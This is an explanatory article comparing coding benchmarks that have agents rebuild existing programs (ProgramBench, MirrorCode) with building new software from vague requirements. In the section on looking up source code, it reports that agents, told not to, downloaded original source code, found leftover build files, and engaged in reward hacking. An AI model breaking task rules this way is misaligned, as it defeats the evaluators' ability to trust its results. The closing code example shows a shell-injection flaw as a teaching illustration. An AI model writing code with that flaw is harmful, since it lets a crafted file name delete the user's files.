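# Coding Benchmarks: Reproducing Existing Software and Building New Products with Unclear Requirements

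## Copying a program and building a new one

Researchers use coding benchmarks, which are sets of programming tasks with a fixed method of grading, to compare AI systems that write software. In some recent benchmarks, the AI system receives a working program without its source code and has to rebuild it. The system's grade depends on how closely its version behaves like the original. In commercial programming, by contrast, a business often wants software for a purpose that no existing program serves, and has only a rough idea of what the software should do.

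These benchmarks test coding agents. A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text, including code. A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a terminal and a file editor. It issues a command, receives the result and picks the next command, until it submits its work. A benchmark score therefore depends on both the model and the agent software around it. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, lists results for Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of command-line tasks, where its success rate ranged from 58.0% to 79.8% depending on the agent software.

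Grading usually relies on tests, each of which runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Software engineers call any source of correct answers an oracle, whether it is a formula, an experienced bookkeeper or another program. In a reproduction benchmark, where an agent rebuilds existing software, the oracle is the original program, also called the reference program. The designers run it on many inputs and turn the recorded outputs into reference tests. They normally keep the grading tests "held-out", or hidden from the agent while it works, so that it cannot write code to fit them. A full pass means that the agent's program passes every grading test of a task. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), one such benchmark, calls the reference program a "comprehensive but opaque oracle". It can supply every answer, but the agent gets one only by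 running the program on the right input.

### A calendar and an invoice reminder

The Unix utility `cal` prints a calendar for a given month and year. For September 1752 it prints only nineteen days, with the 14th following the 2nd, because Britain dropped eleven days that month when it switched to the Gregorian calendar. Italy had switched in 1582, so the output is wrong for an Italian historian, but an agent that copies `cal` must still reproduce it.

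Before the agent started, the programmers who wrote `cal` had decided what counts as correct, and the benchmark's designers had confirmed that decision by picking a version to copy. The standard cannot change during the task, and it will change afterwards only if the designers issue a new edition of the benchmark. If the agent is unsure how `cal` responds to a request for month 13, it can run the original and find out in a second.

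Now suppose that the owner of a firm of eight electricians writes one paragraph asking for an invoice-reminder service. She says that too many customers pay late, and she wants a program that emails them when an invoice is overdue, politely at first and then more firmly, and stops once they have paid. She also wants whoever is in the office to be able to see who has had a reminder. This is a new product, or greenfield software, which means software for a need that no existing program defines.

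An agent could write a program that fits every sentence of that paragraph and still get the job wrong. The owner did not specify whether a customer who has paid half the bill should get the firm email, or whether a builder with five open invoices should get five emails on the same morning. Her largest client has always paid at sixty days and she does not want him chased, but she did not mention him because she only thinks of this exception when she sees his name on the list. Here the owner decides what is correct, together with the bookkeeper who uses the program every day. They make some of these decisions before the work begins, others when they first see a version running, and more after a few months of use. They may also change their minds, and the developer's job includes following those changes even when they contradict the original paragraph.

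The owner is less likely to think of some other needs. Next year she may want text messages as well as emails, which calls for maintainability, or how easily and safely a developer can change the software later. If the new feature stops the old emails from going out, the change has caused a regression, the failure of something that used to work. If the server breaks down, someone has to get the service running again, ideally without sending every reminder twice. This depends on operability, which is how well the people who run a program can deploy, monitor, upgrade and recover it.

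Yang and colleagues compare probing a reference program to asking a product manager questions, such as what should appear when a user runs a command with a particular option. In both cases the developer has to think of the right question. But running a reference program such as `cal` always produces an answer, while a product manager may never have thought about the question, or may answer it and later change her mind. A benchmark can imitate her with a simulated client, a language model that answers the agent's questions from a hidden list of requirements, though somebody must write the list in advance.

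### Lehman's three classes of program

Software engineers drew this contrast long before there were coding agents. In 1980 Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who had studied how IBM's programmers worked, published *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution*, which divides programs into three classes by how they relate to the world. A summary by acolyer (2020), under the same title, quotes the main passages.

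An S-program (S for specification) is one "whose function is formally defined by and derivable from a specification", as quoted in Schwab's (2024) blog post on the paper. Schwab's example is a solution to the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. The programmer only has to solve the problem as stated. According to Lehman and Ramil's *Evolution in Software and Related Areas*, once the users have accepted the specification and the program meets it, the developer has fulfilled the contract, even if the results disappoint. Anyone who wants different results must revise the specification, and a program that meets the revised version is "a new program", even if a programmer made it by editing the old one.

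P-programs solve real-world problems by approximation. The problem statement is only "a model of an abstraction of a real-world situation". It contains unknowns and arbitrary criteria, and it partly reflects the viewpoint of whoever wrote it. Lehman and Ramil give chess programs as an example. The rules of chess are exact, but no machine can work through every possible game, so the program has to approximate. If a P-program's output is unsatisfactory, developers must change the program, because the problem is still the same.

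E-programs "mechanise a human or societal activity". Lehman and Ramil later widened this class to include all programs that operate in the real world or address a problem or activity there. An E-program becomes part of the world it models, and Lehman argued that people must keep changing it as long as they use it, or it will become less and less useful. P-programs also need continual change once they are in real use, which is why Lehman and Ramil mostly leave them aside.

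The reminder service is an E-program. Chasing debts is a human activity, and the program will alter it. For instance, customers may learn that a phone call only ever follows the third email, and start waiting for that email before paying. The owner then needs a new schedule because customers have adapted to the old one, even though it worked as designed. *Software Evolution* (Lehman and Ramil, 2003) describes this loop in general terms. Developing, installing and using a system changes both the activity it supports and the surroundings in which it runs.

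The calendar is harder to classify. A program that did only date arithmetic would be an S-program, because date arithmetic is about as closed a domain as computing offers. But `cal` is a basic Unix command, and Schwab argues that even these are E-programs because so many people use them. People want weeks that start on Monday, or today's date in a different colour, and maintainers add these features. The reference programs in ProgramBench have similar histories, with a median age of 7.9 years and a median of 646 commits, or recorded changes.

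A reproduction benchmark freezes one version from such a history. That version serves as the specification for the length of the task, so the agent faces something very like an S-program even when the reference program is an E-program. But Lehman's S-class presupposes a formal specification that the users have accepted as a complete definition of their problem, whereas a frozen program is a complete record of its own behaviour, including its mistakes. A faithful copy therefore has to repeat any mistakes that the tests touch.

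The classes are definitions, which *Evolution in software systems* (Lehman, Wernick and colleagues, 2006) later refined to produce more testable hypotheses. The claim that E-programs must keep changing is empirical. Its first evidence came from a single IBM operating system, and although data from other systems followed, Lehman and Ramil concede in their 2003 paper that a shortage of data limits the statistics. This shortage weakens Lehman's more ambitious laws, which concern the rate and regularity of change. It matters much less for the observation that people keep asking for changes to software they use.

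### Requirements and specifications

Lehman's scheme explains why the standard for the reminder service keeps changing, but not how anyone turns the owner's paragraph into something a programmer can build. The most useful account of that step comes from Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who worked on the problem in the 1990s. They separate the machine, meaning the computer with its new software, from the environment, the part of the world the machine is meant to affect. A requirement concerns the environment, which Zave calls "the only thing" when it comes to requirements. A specification concerns the machine's behaviour where it meets the environment. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary based on their work, defines a requirement as a property that expresses the customer's desires, and a specification as one that is "intended to be directly implementable and to support satisfaction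 of the requirements".

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) works through the case of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo requires that nobody enter without paying, so the number of entries must never exceed the number of coins. This requirement is clear, but no programmer can implement it as it stands. The machine receives a signal when a coin drops and when a visitor pushes the barrier, but not when someone enters the zoo. It also can't make anyone insert a coin, and can only lock and unlock the barrier.

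Two facts about the turnstile close the gap. Nobody can enter without first pushing the barrier, and the next visitor cannot push until the last one has gone through, so entries never exceed pushes. And nobody can push a locked barrier. It is therefore enough for the machine to keep the barrier locked whenever the pushes so far equal the coins so far. Then

entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins,

and the zoo has what it wanted. The rule about locking is a specification: it mentions only events that the machine can detect or cause, and it depends only on what has already happened. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the general pattern as

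E, S ⊢ R

which means that the requirement R follows by logic from the known properties of the environment, E, together with the specification, S. (This E has nothing to do with Lehman's E-programs.)

The owner of the electrical firm does not want to send reminders to customers who have already paid. The program can detect payments only through the firm's bank feed, so a developer might specify that it sends a reminder seven days after the due date unless the feed shows a transfer with that invoice number. This satisfies the requirement only if customers pay by transfer, quote the right number and pay each invoice separately. If a customer pays by cheque and the firm has not yet deposited it, the program sends a reminder anyway, as its specification requires. Jackson warns of failures of this type, in which software meets its specification but the results "are not what was intended". He also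 notes that a word like "payment" means different things to different speakers, and even to the same speaker at different times.

Jackson uses "requirement" narrowly. He counts functions such as a monthly report of outstanding debts, is unsure about ease of learning, and leaves out deadlines and the choice of programming language. In everyday use, a requirement is anything the people who want the software need it to do or be. In that sense, the owner's wish for a program she can afford to have changed next year is as much a requirement as the emails are.

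In these terms, an agent that copies `cal` starts from S. Other people studied what users of a calendar want, decided what the machine should do, and wrote a program that does it. The agent has to work out that program's behaviour and write code that matches it. This can be very hard for a large program, but the grade doesn't depend on R or E. For the reminder service, nobody has worked out S. Finding it requires learning how the firm's customers actually pay, and correct programming can't fix a mistake made at that stage.

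### From single functions to whole programs

Coding benchmarks have moved to larger tasks and given the agent more freedom in how to do them, but the correct behaviour is still settled before the agent begins. In HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, a model writes one short function from a description, and tests check the result. SWE-bench, from 2023, uses real repositories, the shared folders in which projects keep their code. The agent receives an issue, usually a bug report, and must change the code so that certain failing tests pass and the ones that passed before still do. Those tests come from the change that the project's own developers made to resolve the issue. As Gorinova and colleagues point out, this also selects for issues that somebody had already described clearly and fixed cleanly. Commit0, from 2024, gives models 54 Python libraries with the functions emptied out, and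 the models must fill them in again. ProgramBench and Epoch AI's MirrorCode, both from 2026, cover whole programs, and ProgramBench lets the agent choose the language and the structure of the code.

There is some reason to expect skill at reproducing programs to carry over to building new ones. Lehman thought an E-program could always be divided further until each part could be built as an S-program, and an agent that reliably builds to a fixed standard should be good at building those parts. Someone still has to choose the division and write a specification for each part, and Lehman considered the finished parts complete and correct only for the moment. An agent that reproduces `cal`, including the nineteen days of September 1752, has met a standard that other people set and then left unchanged. It is unclear how well that success predicts the agent's chances with the reminder service for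 the owner of the electrical firm.

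## How benchmarks of program reproduction work

A researcher who wants to test a coding agent on a task that involves weeks of work needs a way to grade the result that doesn't take weeks. If the task is to reproduce an existing program, a computer can compare the copy's outputs with the original's, however long the code is.

The format also leaves the design to the agent. John Yang, a Stanford doctoral student who helped create SWE-bench and ProgramBench, explains this choice in Snorkel AI's interview *Benchtalks #2* (2026). Commit0 keeps the original function and class headers so that the library's own tests can call them, and Yang thinks these headers already determine much of the design. His co-author Kilian Lieret suggested judging the finished program instead of its implementation, so ProgramBench's tests only run the program from the command line, as a user would.

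Yang was also looking for longer tasks. He estimates that an agent takes 20 to 40 steps on a SWE-bench issue and around a hundred on a ProgramBench task. He says he couldn't write FFmpeg, a widely used tool for converting audio and video, from scratch in a month, but that a model might. The researchers could still grade the model's version by comparing it with the original.

### Building a ProgramBench task

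Yang and colleagues released ProgramBench in May 2026. Its 200 tasks come from open-source GitHub projects that produce standalone programs. The projects range from 212 to about 2.7 million lines of code, with a median of 8,635, and include the text-search tool ripgrep, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter.

A coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 did most of the construction. It first compiled each project's source code into an executable, a file of machine instructions that the computer can run. It then wrote the tests, using the source code, the documentation and any existing tests. As it worked, it measured which lines of source code the tests had not yet reached. An automatic checker flagged weak tests for revision, such as those that only checked that the program exited without an error. The designers then dropped every test that the original program did not pass reliably or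 that a dummy program could pass. This left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task. In a sample of 100 programs, the tests ran about four-fifths of the code on average.

The designers then put the executable into a fresh, isolated environment. They had first tried building the program in place and then having an agent delete the source code, but that agent often missed hidden files left over from the build, and the agents under test found them.

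The agent being tested receives the executable, its user documentation and any sample files it could not reasonably make itself, such as images. It has no internet connection. File permissions let the agent run the executable but not read it, so the agent cannot use a decompiler to turn the machine instructions back into something like source code.

The agent has up to six hours and 1,000 steps. It submits source code and a script that builds the program. The grading software deletes any copy of the original from the submission, builds the new program and runs the hidden tests on it. The tests check things like the program's printed text, its exit code (a number that reports success or failure) and its changes to files.

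This method only suits programs that behave the same way every time and need nothing from outside. The designers left out a Wikipedia reader, a tool that downloads other tools, and a chess program that finds opponents through a website. They would also have to leave out the electrical firm's invoice-reminder service, because it relies on a bank feed and sending email.

ProgramBench's main score is the share of tasks on which the agent achieves a full pass. This is a strict standard. Suppose a copy had an independent 99.9% chance of passing each of 770 tests. Its chance of passing all of them would be

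0.999^770 ≈ 0.46,

and with a 99% chance on each test it would be about 0.0004. Real tests are not independent, because one missing feature can fail fifty of them at once, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly small errors add up. Yang and colleagues also report how often an agent passes at least 95% of a task's tests. They warn that this softer score is only good for comparing models, since even one failed test can point to a fundamental flaw.

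### ProgramBench scores

Yang and colleagues first tested nine models, all with the same simple agent software, mini-SWE-agent. None fully passed any task. Claude Opus 4.7 did best on the softer score, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3.0% of tasks, or six programs. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 2.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%, while the other six models never did. Mostly the same programs were hard for every model, and all of the models did better on small command-line tools, such as the file manager nnn, than on FFmpeg or the PHP interpreter.

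The agents chose to submit their work in 98.1% of the 1,800 runs, and only one run reached the step limit. GPT 5.4 cost 33 cents on average and issued a median of 17 commands per task, which is very few for exploring a program of several thousand lines, let alone rewriting it. But issuing many commands didn't ensure success. Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued a median of 868, yet it reached the 95% mark less often than Opus 4.7 and cost about seven times as much per task.

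About a week after the release, GPT-5.5 became the first model to fully pass a task. The program was cmatrix, a terminal animation and one of the easiest tasks in the set. Yang told Snorkel AI that the model had written its version entirely in Python, although the original was in another language. He guessed that a model would solve 80% of the tasks in a year to a year and a half, and called one year his optimistic estimate.

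These results are from May 2026 and are a poor guide to models released since. Scores for some newer models are also hard to interpret. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, charts how often this happened on various benchmarks, and the rate for ProgramBench is 100%. A ProgramBench score reported for Fable 5 would therefore be at least partly a score for Opus 4.8. ProgramBench may trigger the safeguards because its instructions introduce the task as reverse engineering, which hackers also do, but this is a guess.

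Such substitutions can change a score substantially. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives results for the next version, which the company ran with two other Claude models as substitutes. On SRE Bench, the substitutes helped with 195 of 262 tasks. Counting those tasks as failures lowers the score from 22.90% to 10.69%.

### MirrorCode

MirrorCode comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. METR, which measures how well AI systems complete long tasks on their own, funded it and helped develop it. In April 2026, METR announced preliminary results in a short post, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026), whose full title describes them as evidence that AI can already do "some weeks-long coding tasks". The full benchmark followed in June.

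Epoch AI's benchmark has 25 programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography, data compression and biology. As in ProgramBench, the agent can run the original program and read its documentation, but has no access to the source code or the internet. Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, which come from the original project's own tests, real-world data and language models. Epoch AI holds out 34% of the tests on average and gives the agent the rest, along with a tool that scores its program against them at any time.

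A task counts as solved only if the copy passes all the visible and hidden tests. Its output must match the original program's exactly, including error messages. MirrorCode also prescribes the programming language, and each program becomes a separate task for each language the agent has to write it in. The published part of the benchmark has 132 tasks, made from 22 programs.

The budgets are unusually large. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, many coding benchmarks limit spending to $1 to $10 per task, even when a person would need weeks to do the work. Its own evaluation allowed up to a billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, for each attempt at a small or medium-sized program, and it set no time limit. One attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. When the record of a run grows too long for the model to process at once, the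 agent software condenses the earlier part so the model can continue.

Epoch AI's main example is gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, though such estimates are very uncertain. The best copies passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only one for a rarely used command that edits dates. Gotree therefore counts as unsolved under MirrorCode's rule, although Epoch AI reasonably calls the result near-perfect.

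The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode* reports that, in the June results, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. All the models reliably rebuilt the small programs, and none solved any of the large ones. Failed copies still typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and rebuilt only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

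Epoch AI has since changed the set-up for its regularly updated leaderboard, which now uses only the 15 medium and large programs, each in two languages. These are usually Go, which is widely used, and Ada, which has much less public code to learn from. The agent gets three attempts at each of the 30 tasks, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, and the score is the average share of full passes. Epoch AI warns that these scores are not directly comparable with those in the paper. A model that can only rebuild small programs would score above zero in the June results but zero on the leaderboard, while the larger budget could help on the medium-sized programs.

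### Why one began at zero and the other above half

| | ProgramBench, May 2026 | MirrorCode, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200 | 25 |
| Tests the agent can see | none | about two-thirds |
| Scoring tool during the work | no | yes |
| Programming language | agent's choice | set by the task |
| Limit per attempt | 6 hours and 1,000 steps | 1 billion tokens for small and medium programs, no time limit |
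| Full passes, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 56% |

Both evaluations tested Claude Opus 4.7 and required every test to pass, so a difference in model or pass mark can't explain the gap. Program size may explain part of it, because MirrorCode's score includes small programs that every model can rebuild. But gotree is about twice as long as the median ProgramBench program, and Opus 4.7 passed all but one of gotree's tests. The two set-ups also differ in several other ways, so any ranking of the remaining causes is an inference.

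MirrorCode's visible tests are probably its most important difference from ProgramBench. The agent can learn from them what kinds of input will be graded. If one of the visible tests for `cal` used September 1752, the agent would see the missing days and could then look for other oddities around them. In ProgramBench, it would have to know the history of the calendar or come across the month by chance. MirrorCode's hidden tests come from the same sources as the visible ones, so an agent that passes all the visible tests has a good chance of passing the hidden ones.

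The scoring tool also helps the agent decide when to stop. In MirrorCode, failing visible tests show the agent that its program is unfinished, whereas a ProgramBench agent has only the comparisons it thinks to make itself. The high rate of voluntary submissions on ProgramBench suggests that many agents mistook unfinished programs for finished ones. More time alone probably wouldn't have raised ProgramBench scores much, since so few runs used the time they had. A scoring tool and a large budget could matter more together than either would alone, because the tool gives the agent a reason to continue and the budget allows it to. Opus 4.7 spent $251 on gotree but averaged $3.81 per ProgramBench task.

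The choice of programs and tests may also have made ProgramBench harder. The tests were written by an agent that could read the source code, so it could target behaviour that someone who only runs the program would be unlikely to find. Yang and colleagues accept this and consider thorough exploration part of what the benchmark measures. They also argue that every task is solvable, because the agent being tested can run the same command as the test and see the correct output. They checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option or subcommand.

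One critic has since disputed this, reporting that the tests for seqtk, a tool for genetic data, use two subcommands that the documentation given to the agent does not mention. The agent would have to guess that these subcommands exist before it could try them. If such omissions are common, part of ProgramBench's difficulty comes from its documentation and has little to do with programming skill. ProgramBench Vetted is a later, repaired edition. Its scores should be kept separate from the original's because repairs can change which copies pass.

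Epoch AI says that its own tasks contain enough information to be fair. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) argues that MirrorCode is too easy, because its programs are mostly collections of standard functions with little architecture connecting them, so a model can build them one small piece at a time. That description fits gotree, a toolkit with 40 separate commands, fairly well, but it fits an interpreter less well because an interpreter's parts have to work together on every program it runs. No model had solved a large program by June, which is consistent with the reader's view, but large programs also offer more chances to get a detail wrong.

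A direct test would be to give agents two-thirds of the ProgramBench tests and a tool for running them, and change nothing else. If scores rose towards MirrorCode's, feedback would be the main cause of the gap. If they stayed near zero, the budgets or the programs would be more likely explanations.

### Memorised code

Both benchmarks use open-source programs, so a model may have seen the original source code during training and could reproduce parts of it from memory, even with internet access blocked.

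Yang and colleagues looked for signs of memorization by forcing the agents to use a different programming language from the original. A model that had been reproducing the original code from memory should do worse under this restriction. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 dropped noticeably, but the three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the rest hardly changed. The researchers suggest that models don't reliably choose the language they work best in, so forcing a change sometimes moves them to a better one. The share of programs written in Python rose from 36% to 51%.

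This is evidence against word-for-word copying, at least for the models whose scores held up. It is weaker evidence against the use of memory in general, because a model that remembers how a program is organised can use that knowledge in any language. The two Claude models' scores may have dropped because they had relied on memory or because they are worse at the languages they had to use.

Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, though it cannot rule out that it contributed, and expects the same abilities to carry over to unseen code. The comparison would be more convincing if the two groups of programs were equally hard. Models are more likely to have memorised famous programs, but these also tend to be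 large, so a model could remember parts of one and still fail to rebuild it. Epoch AI also keeps three of the 25 programs private, which makes it harder for developers to train models on those tasks, deliberately or accidentally.

### Looking up the source code

An agent with internet access can look up a program's source code instead of recalling it from memory. In early trials of ProgramBench, Claude Opus 4.5 identified a program's project from its help text and downloaded the source code from GitHub, which left almost nothing of the task to do.

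Yang and colleagues then measured how common this was. They gave four models unrestricted internet access but told them not to look up the source code. Nine language models from three companies read the record of each run and voted on whether the agent had broken the rules. A majority found violations on 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT 5 mini, a much weaker model. In most violations, the agent looked up the source code. Some agents copied the project from GitHub, and others used a package manager to download and install it, then read the code that came with it.

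These percentages depend on what counts as source lookup. For the three stronger models, the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks. In two of these cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did something a human programmer would do without hesitation. While rebuilding a program called handlr, it read the code of general-purpose libraries that the original also used. Five judges called this source lookup and four did not. In the other case, it read a project's public reference pages online, which four judges called source lookup and five did not.

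The designers decided to block the internet. Yang told Snorkel AI that he would like to see agents look up related code or a language's documentation, as people do, but that he wanted every improvement in the score to be beyond doubt. The designers kept the rules in the agent's instructions, mainly so that it wouldn't waste steps on attempts that could not work. Snorkel AI (2026), presenting its own benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, mentions that the ProgramBench team has since written about reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by a route the designers did not intend, even with the internet blocked.

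MirrorCode blocks the internet too, and it grades the agent's program on a separate system that doesn't have the original, so a program that secretly calls the original will fail. Epoch AI also explicitly told agents to cheat to get a high score, and none succeeded against the current version. This is a useful check, but it only covers the agents and cheating methods available at the time.

### Benchmarks that start from something else

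Other benchmarks of this kind give the agent something other than a working program. RepoZero provides a description of the interface, meaning the functions or commands that other people and programs can call. Zero2Repo and NL2Repo-Pro provide a written specification, and RepoMod-Bench provides the source code. Yang and colleagues describe two older benchmarks. DevBench provides a product requirements document and design diagrams, and NL2Repo-Bench includes a description of the expected structure in ordinary language.

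The skill that matters most depends on what the agent is given. An agent with the source code of `cal` can read how the program handles the days missing from September 1752, and mostly has to reproduce that behaviour in new code. From an interface description, it would learn that `cal` accepts a month and a year, but not necessarily what the program prints for that month. With a written specification, the agent depends on the author having mentioned the missing days, and if the text is unclear, it may have no program to run to check. Scores from these benchmarks therefore aren't interchangeable, even when the programs are of similar size.

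A written specification has to be more complete than what the owner of the electrical firm provides, though it looks like the closest match. Hidden tests are fair only if the specification defines the correct behavior in the cases they check, so its author has to decide beforehand what the owner left open, such as what happens when a customer pays half the bill.

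## What passing every reference test proves

When an agent achieves a full pass, it is tempting to conclude that it has built a good product, but that conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The tests represent all the inputs the program will receive.
2. Two programs that give the same output behave in the same way.
3. Two programs that behave in the same way are equally good.
4. The reference program was right.
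5. The reference program does what its users need now.

The full pass itself supports none of these, so each needs evidence of its own.

### Whether the tests represent all inputs

No set of tests can try every input. If the tests were a random sample of real use, though, statistics would limit how often the copy could fail. Let p be the share of real uses on which it fails, and suppose the tests are n independent draws from real use. The chance of passing them all is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

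(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For ProgramBench's median of 770 tests, the bound is

3/770 ≈ 0.39%.

A program that passes every test could therefore still fail up to 3,900 times per million uses. If the electrical firm's reminder service had passed 770 such tests and sent 2,000 emails a year, up to about eight emails a year could be wrong. The upper bound on the failure rate is 1.3% for the ProgramBench task with the fewest tests (224) and 0.02% for the one with the most (14,645). Lowering it to one failure per million would take three million tests for each program, about twelve times as many as ProgramBench has for all 200 programs.

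But ProgramBench's tests are not random draws from real use. The agent that wrote them was looking for code that no earlier test had reached, so a rarely used option may have as many tests as a common one. This could make the tests harder than ordinary use. On the other hand, the tests are not independent, so 770 of them carry less information than 770 independent draws would. So the real failure rate could be above or below 0.39%.

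The bound also doesn't apply to an attacker's inputs. It describes an average over ordinary use, but an attacker searches for one input that breaks the program and then uses it every time. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports a vulnerability in FFmpeg that went unnoticed for 16 years. According to Anthropic, whose model found it, automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times. If those runs had been random samples of real use, the 3/n rule would have put the failure rate below one in a million even though the program was vulnerable.

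### Coverage and the strength of the checks

Yang and colleagues also measured their tests' line coverage, the share of the original program's lines that run during the tests. It averaged 79.7%, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. Coverage was lower for some of the large programs, at 46.7% for FFmpeg and 13.0% for Doxygen, which generates documentation from source code. A copy of Doxygen could therefore pass every test without being compared with most of the original code.

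High coverage can also mislead, because a line that runs correctly once may fail on another value. Suppose a copy of `cal` decides whether a year is a leap year with this line:

```python
leap = year % 4 == 0
```

Tests for 2023 and 2024 run the whole line and pass, but the line is wrong for 1900, which was not a leap year. In addition, Yang and colleagues measured coverage on the original program. The copy is different code and may contain lines that none of the tests run.

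Coverage also doesn't measure whether a test checks the result properly. An obviously wrong dummy program passed 18.5% of the tests written without the automatic quality checks. It passed 3.7% of those written with them, and the designers then dropped the tests it had passed as well. Four leading models scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the stricter tests written with the checks.

But a dummy program is easy to reject, so it matters more whether tests can detect a program that is almost right. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) studied this in *TestSuiteBench* for tests that agents write from a specification. They wrote detailed specifications for 165 of ProgramBench's programs and made an average of 74 "mutants" per program, which are versions of the original that each break one requirement. The agent receives only the specification and writes a set of tests. Its score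 is the share of mutants that fail at least one of the tests that the original passes.

Claude Opus 5 did best, but its tests caught only 55.5% of the mutants. 96.1% of its tests were valid, and the programs it built from the same specifications passed 91.8% of the reference tests, so misunderstanding the specifications does not explain the mutants it missed. GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1%, and the other four models each caught less than 40%. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the original program to experiment with raised its score only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

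The agents often tested a feature in its simplest form and left out combinations of inputs. For example, the code-search tool ast-grep can search several files at once, and one mutant ignored every file after the first. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests missed this because they used one file at a time, while Opus 5's used two and caught it. Another mutant was supposed to produce a script for Elvish, a command-line shell, but produced one for a different shell. Opus 5's test missed this because it checked only that the script was long and mentioned the right commands.

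This weakness is serious for a new product, which has no reference tests. An agent working alone has to write its own, and the best agent's tests missed nearly half of the planted faults. Those faults may not resemble the ones programmers make, but the specifications were far more detailed than usual. When Egashira and colleagues replaced 30 of the specifications with the projects' own documentation, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on those programs fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

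The results are only indirect evidence about ProgramBench's tests, because an agent that could read the source code wrote most of them, and about a fifth came from the original projects. Egashira and colleagues also kept only mutants that the reference tests caught, so their benchmark can't show what the reference tests miss.

Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, found larger gaps. They had Claude Opus 4.8 agents write new versions of ten Linux utilities from the documentation, along with tests. The new `less`, which displays text files, passed 1,217 of 1,221 tests even though eleven of its options did nothing. Some of the tests only checked that the program accepted an option. The new `make`, which builds software, passed all of the agents' tests but at first could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers found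 this when they tried to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages with it, and fixing the problems took about another week.

Random testing can also find errors that a fixed set of tests misses. In *WFDB-x*, Sameni (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to rebuild WFDB, a C software package for medical recordings such as electrocardiograms, in seven other languages. All the versions pass 1,098 reference tests. Late in the project, a program called a fuzzer generated random recordings and options, compared each version with the original, and found errors in versions that had already passed every test that existed at the time.

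In the final round, the C++, Rust and Python versions each had to match the original on at least 2,000 random cases. Because the cases were drawn at random, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.15% on the rate of differences. But this bound holds only for the kinds of recordings the fuzzer generates, which may differ from those that hospitals make.

### What equal output leaves out

A program can do things that matter to its users besides printing text and changing files. For example, when the original WFDB software opens a recording, it also requests an optional information file from a server. If the user gave the recording's full path on their computer, the request includes that path. One copy of the software could leave out this request, and another could send the same information to somebody else, while both still print the right numbers. A benchmark that blocks the internet and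 checks only the output would give both copies the same result as the original.

A program's output can also depend on the computer's settings and operating system. Sameni ran the tests with one time zone and one language setting, on one type of Linux system, and calls for broader testing on Windows and macOS. Two versions of the reminder service might match on every due date in one time zone but not in another.

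Some behaviour depends on timing. The bookkeeper might record a payment just as the program is preparing that customer's reminder, and whether the email goes out could depend on a few milliseconds. ProgramBench tends to exclude such behaviour because the original program has to pass every test reliably. Zietsman (2026) argues that timing errors like this, and failures when part of a network goes down, depend on conditions that don't exist when someone writes the specification. Zietsman recommends monitoring the running system to find them, but acknowledges that newer testing methods can already catch some of them earlier.

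### Equal behaviour and unequal quality

Suppose the electrical firm wants a small program that lists unpaid invoices. It receives the names of two files, one with the numbers of all invoices sent and the other with the numbers of those paid. An agent might write this:

```python
import sys

sent_file, paid_file = sys.argv[1:]

with open(paid_file) as f:
    paid = set(f.read().split())

with open(sent_file) as f:
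    for invoice in f.read().split():
        if invoice not in paid:
            print(invoice)
```

Another agent might write this:

```python
import os, sys

a = os.popen("cat " + sys.argv[1]).read().split()
b = os.popen("cat " + sys.argv[2]).read().split()
for x in a:
    if b.count(x) < 1: print(x)
```

If the firm has sent invoices 101, 102 and 103 and received payment for 102, both programs print 101 and 103. Their output would also match on hundreds of similar tests with ordinary file names.

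The first program stores the paid invoices in a set, which lets Python look up a number almost immediately. The second goes through the whole list of paid invoices for every invoice sent. Nobody would notice the difference with ten invoices, but with 100,000 in each file the second program makes ten billion comparisons. It is also harder to read, because a developer has to work out what `a`, `b` and `x` stand for before changing anything.

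The most dangerous difference is how they open files. The second program inserts each file name into a command and runs it in the operating system's shell. If someone supplies the name `paid.txt; rm -r invoices`, the shell displays `paid.txt` and then deletes the `invoices` folder. The first program would only look for a file with that full name and report an error.

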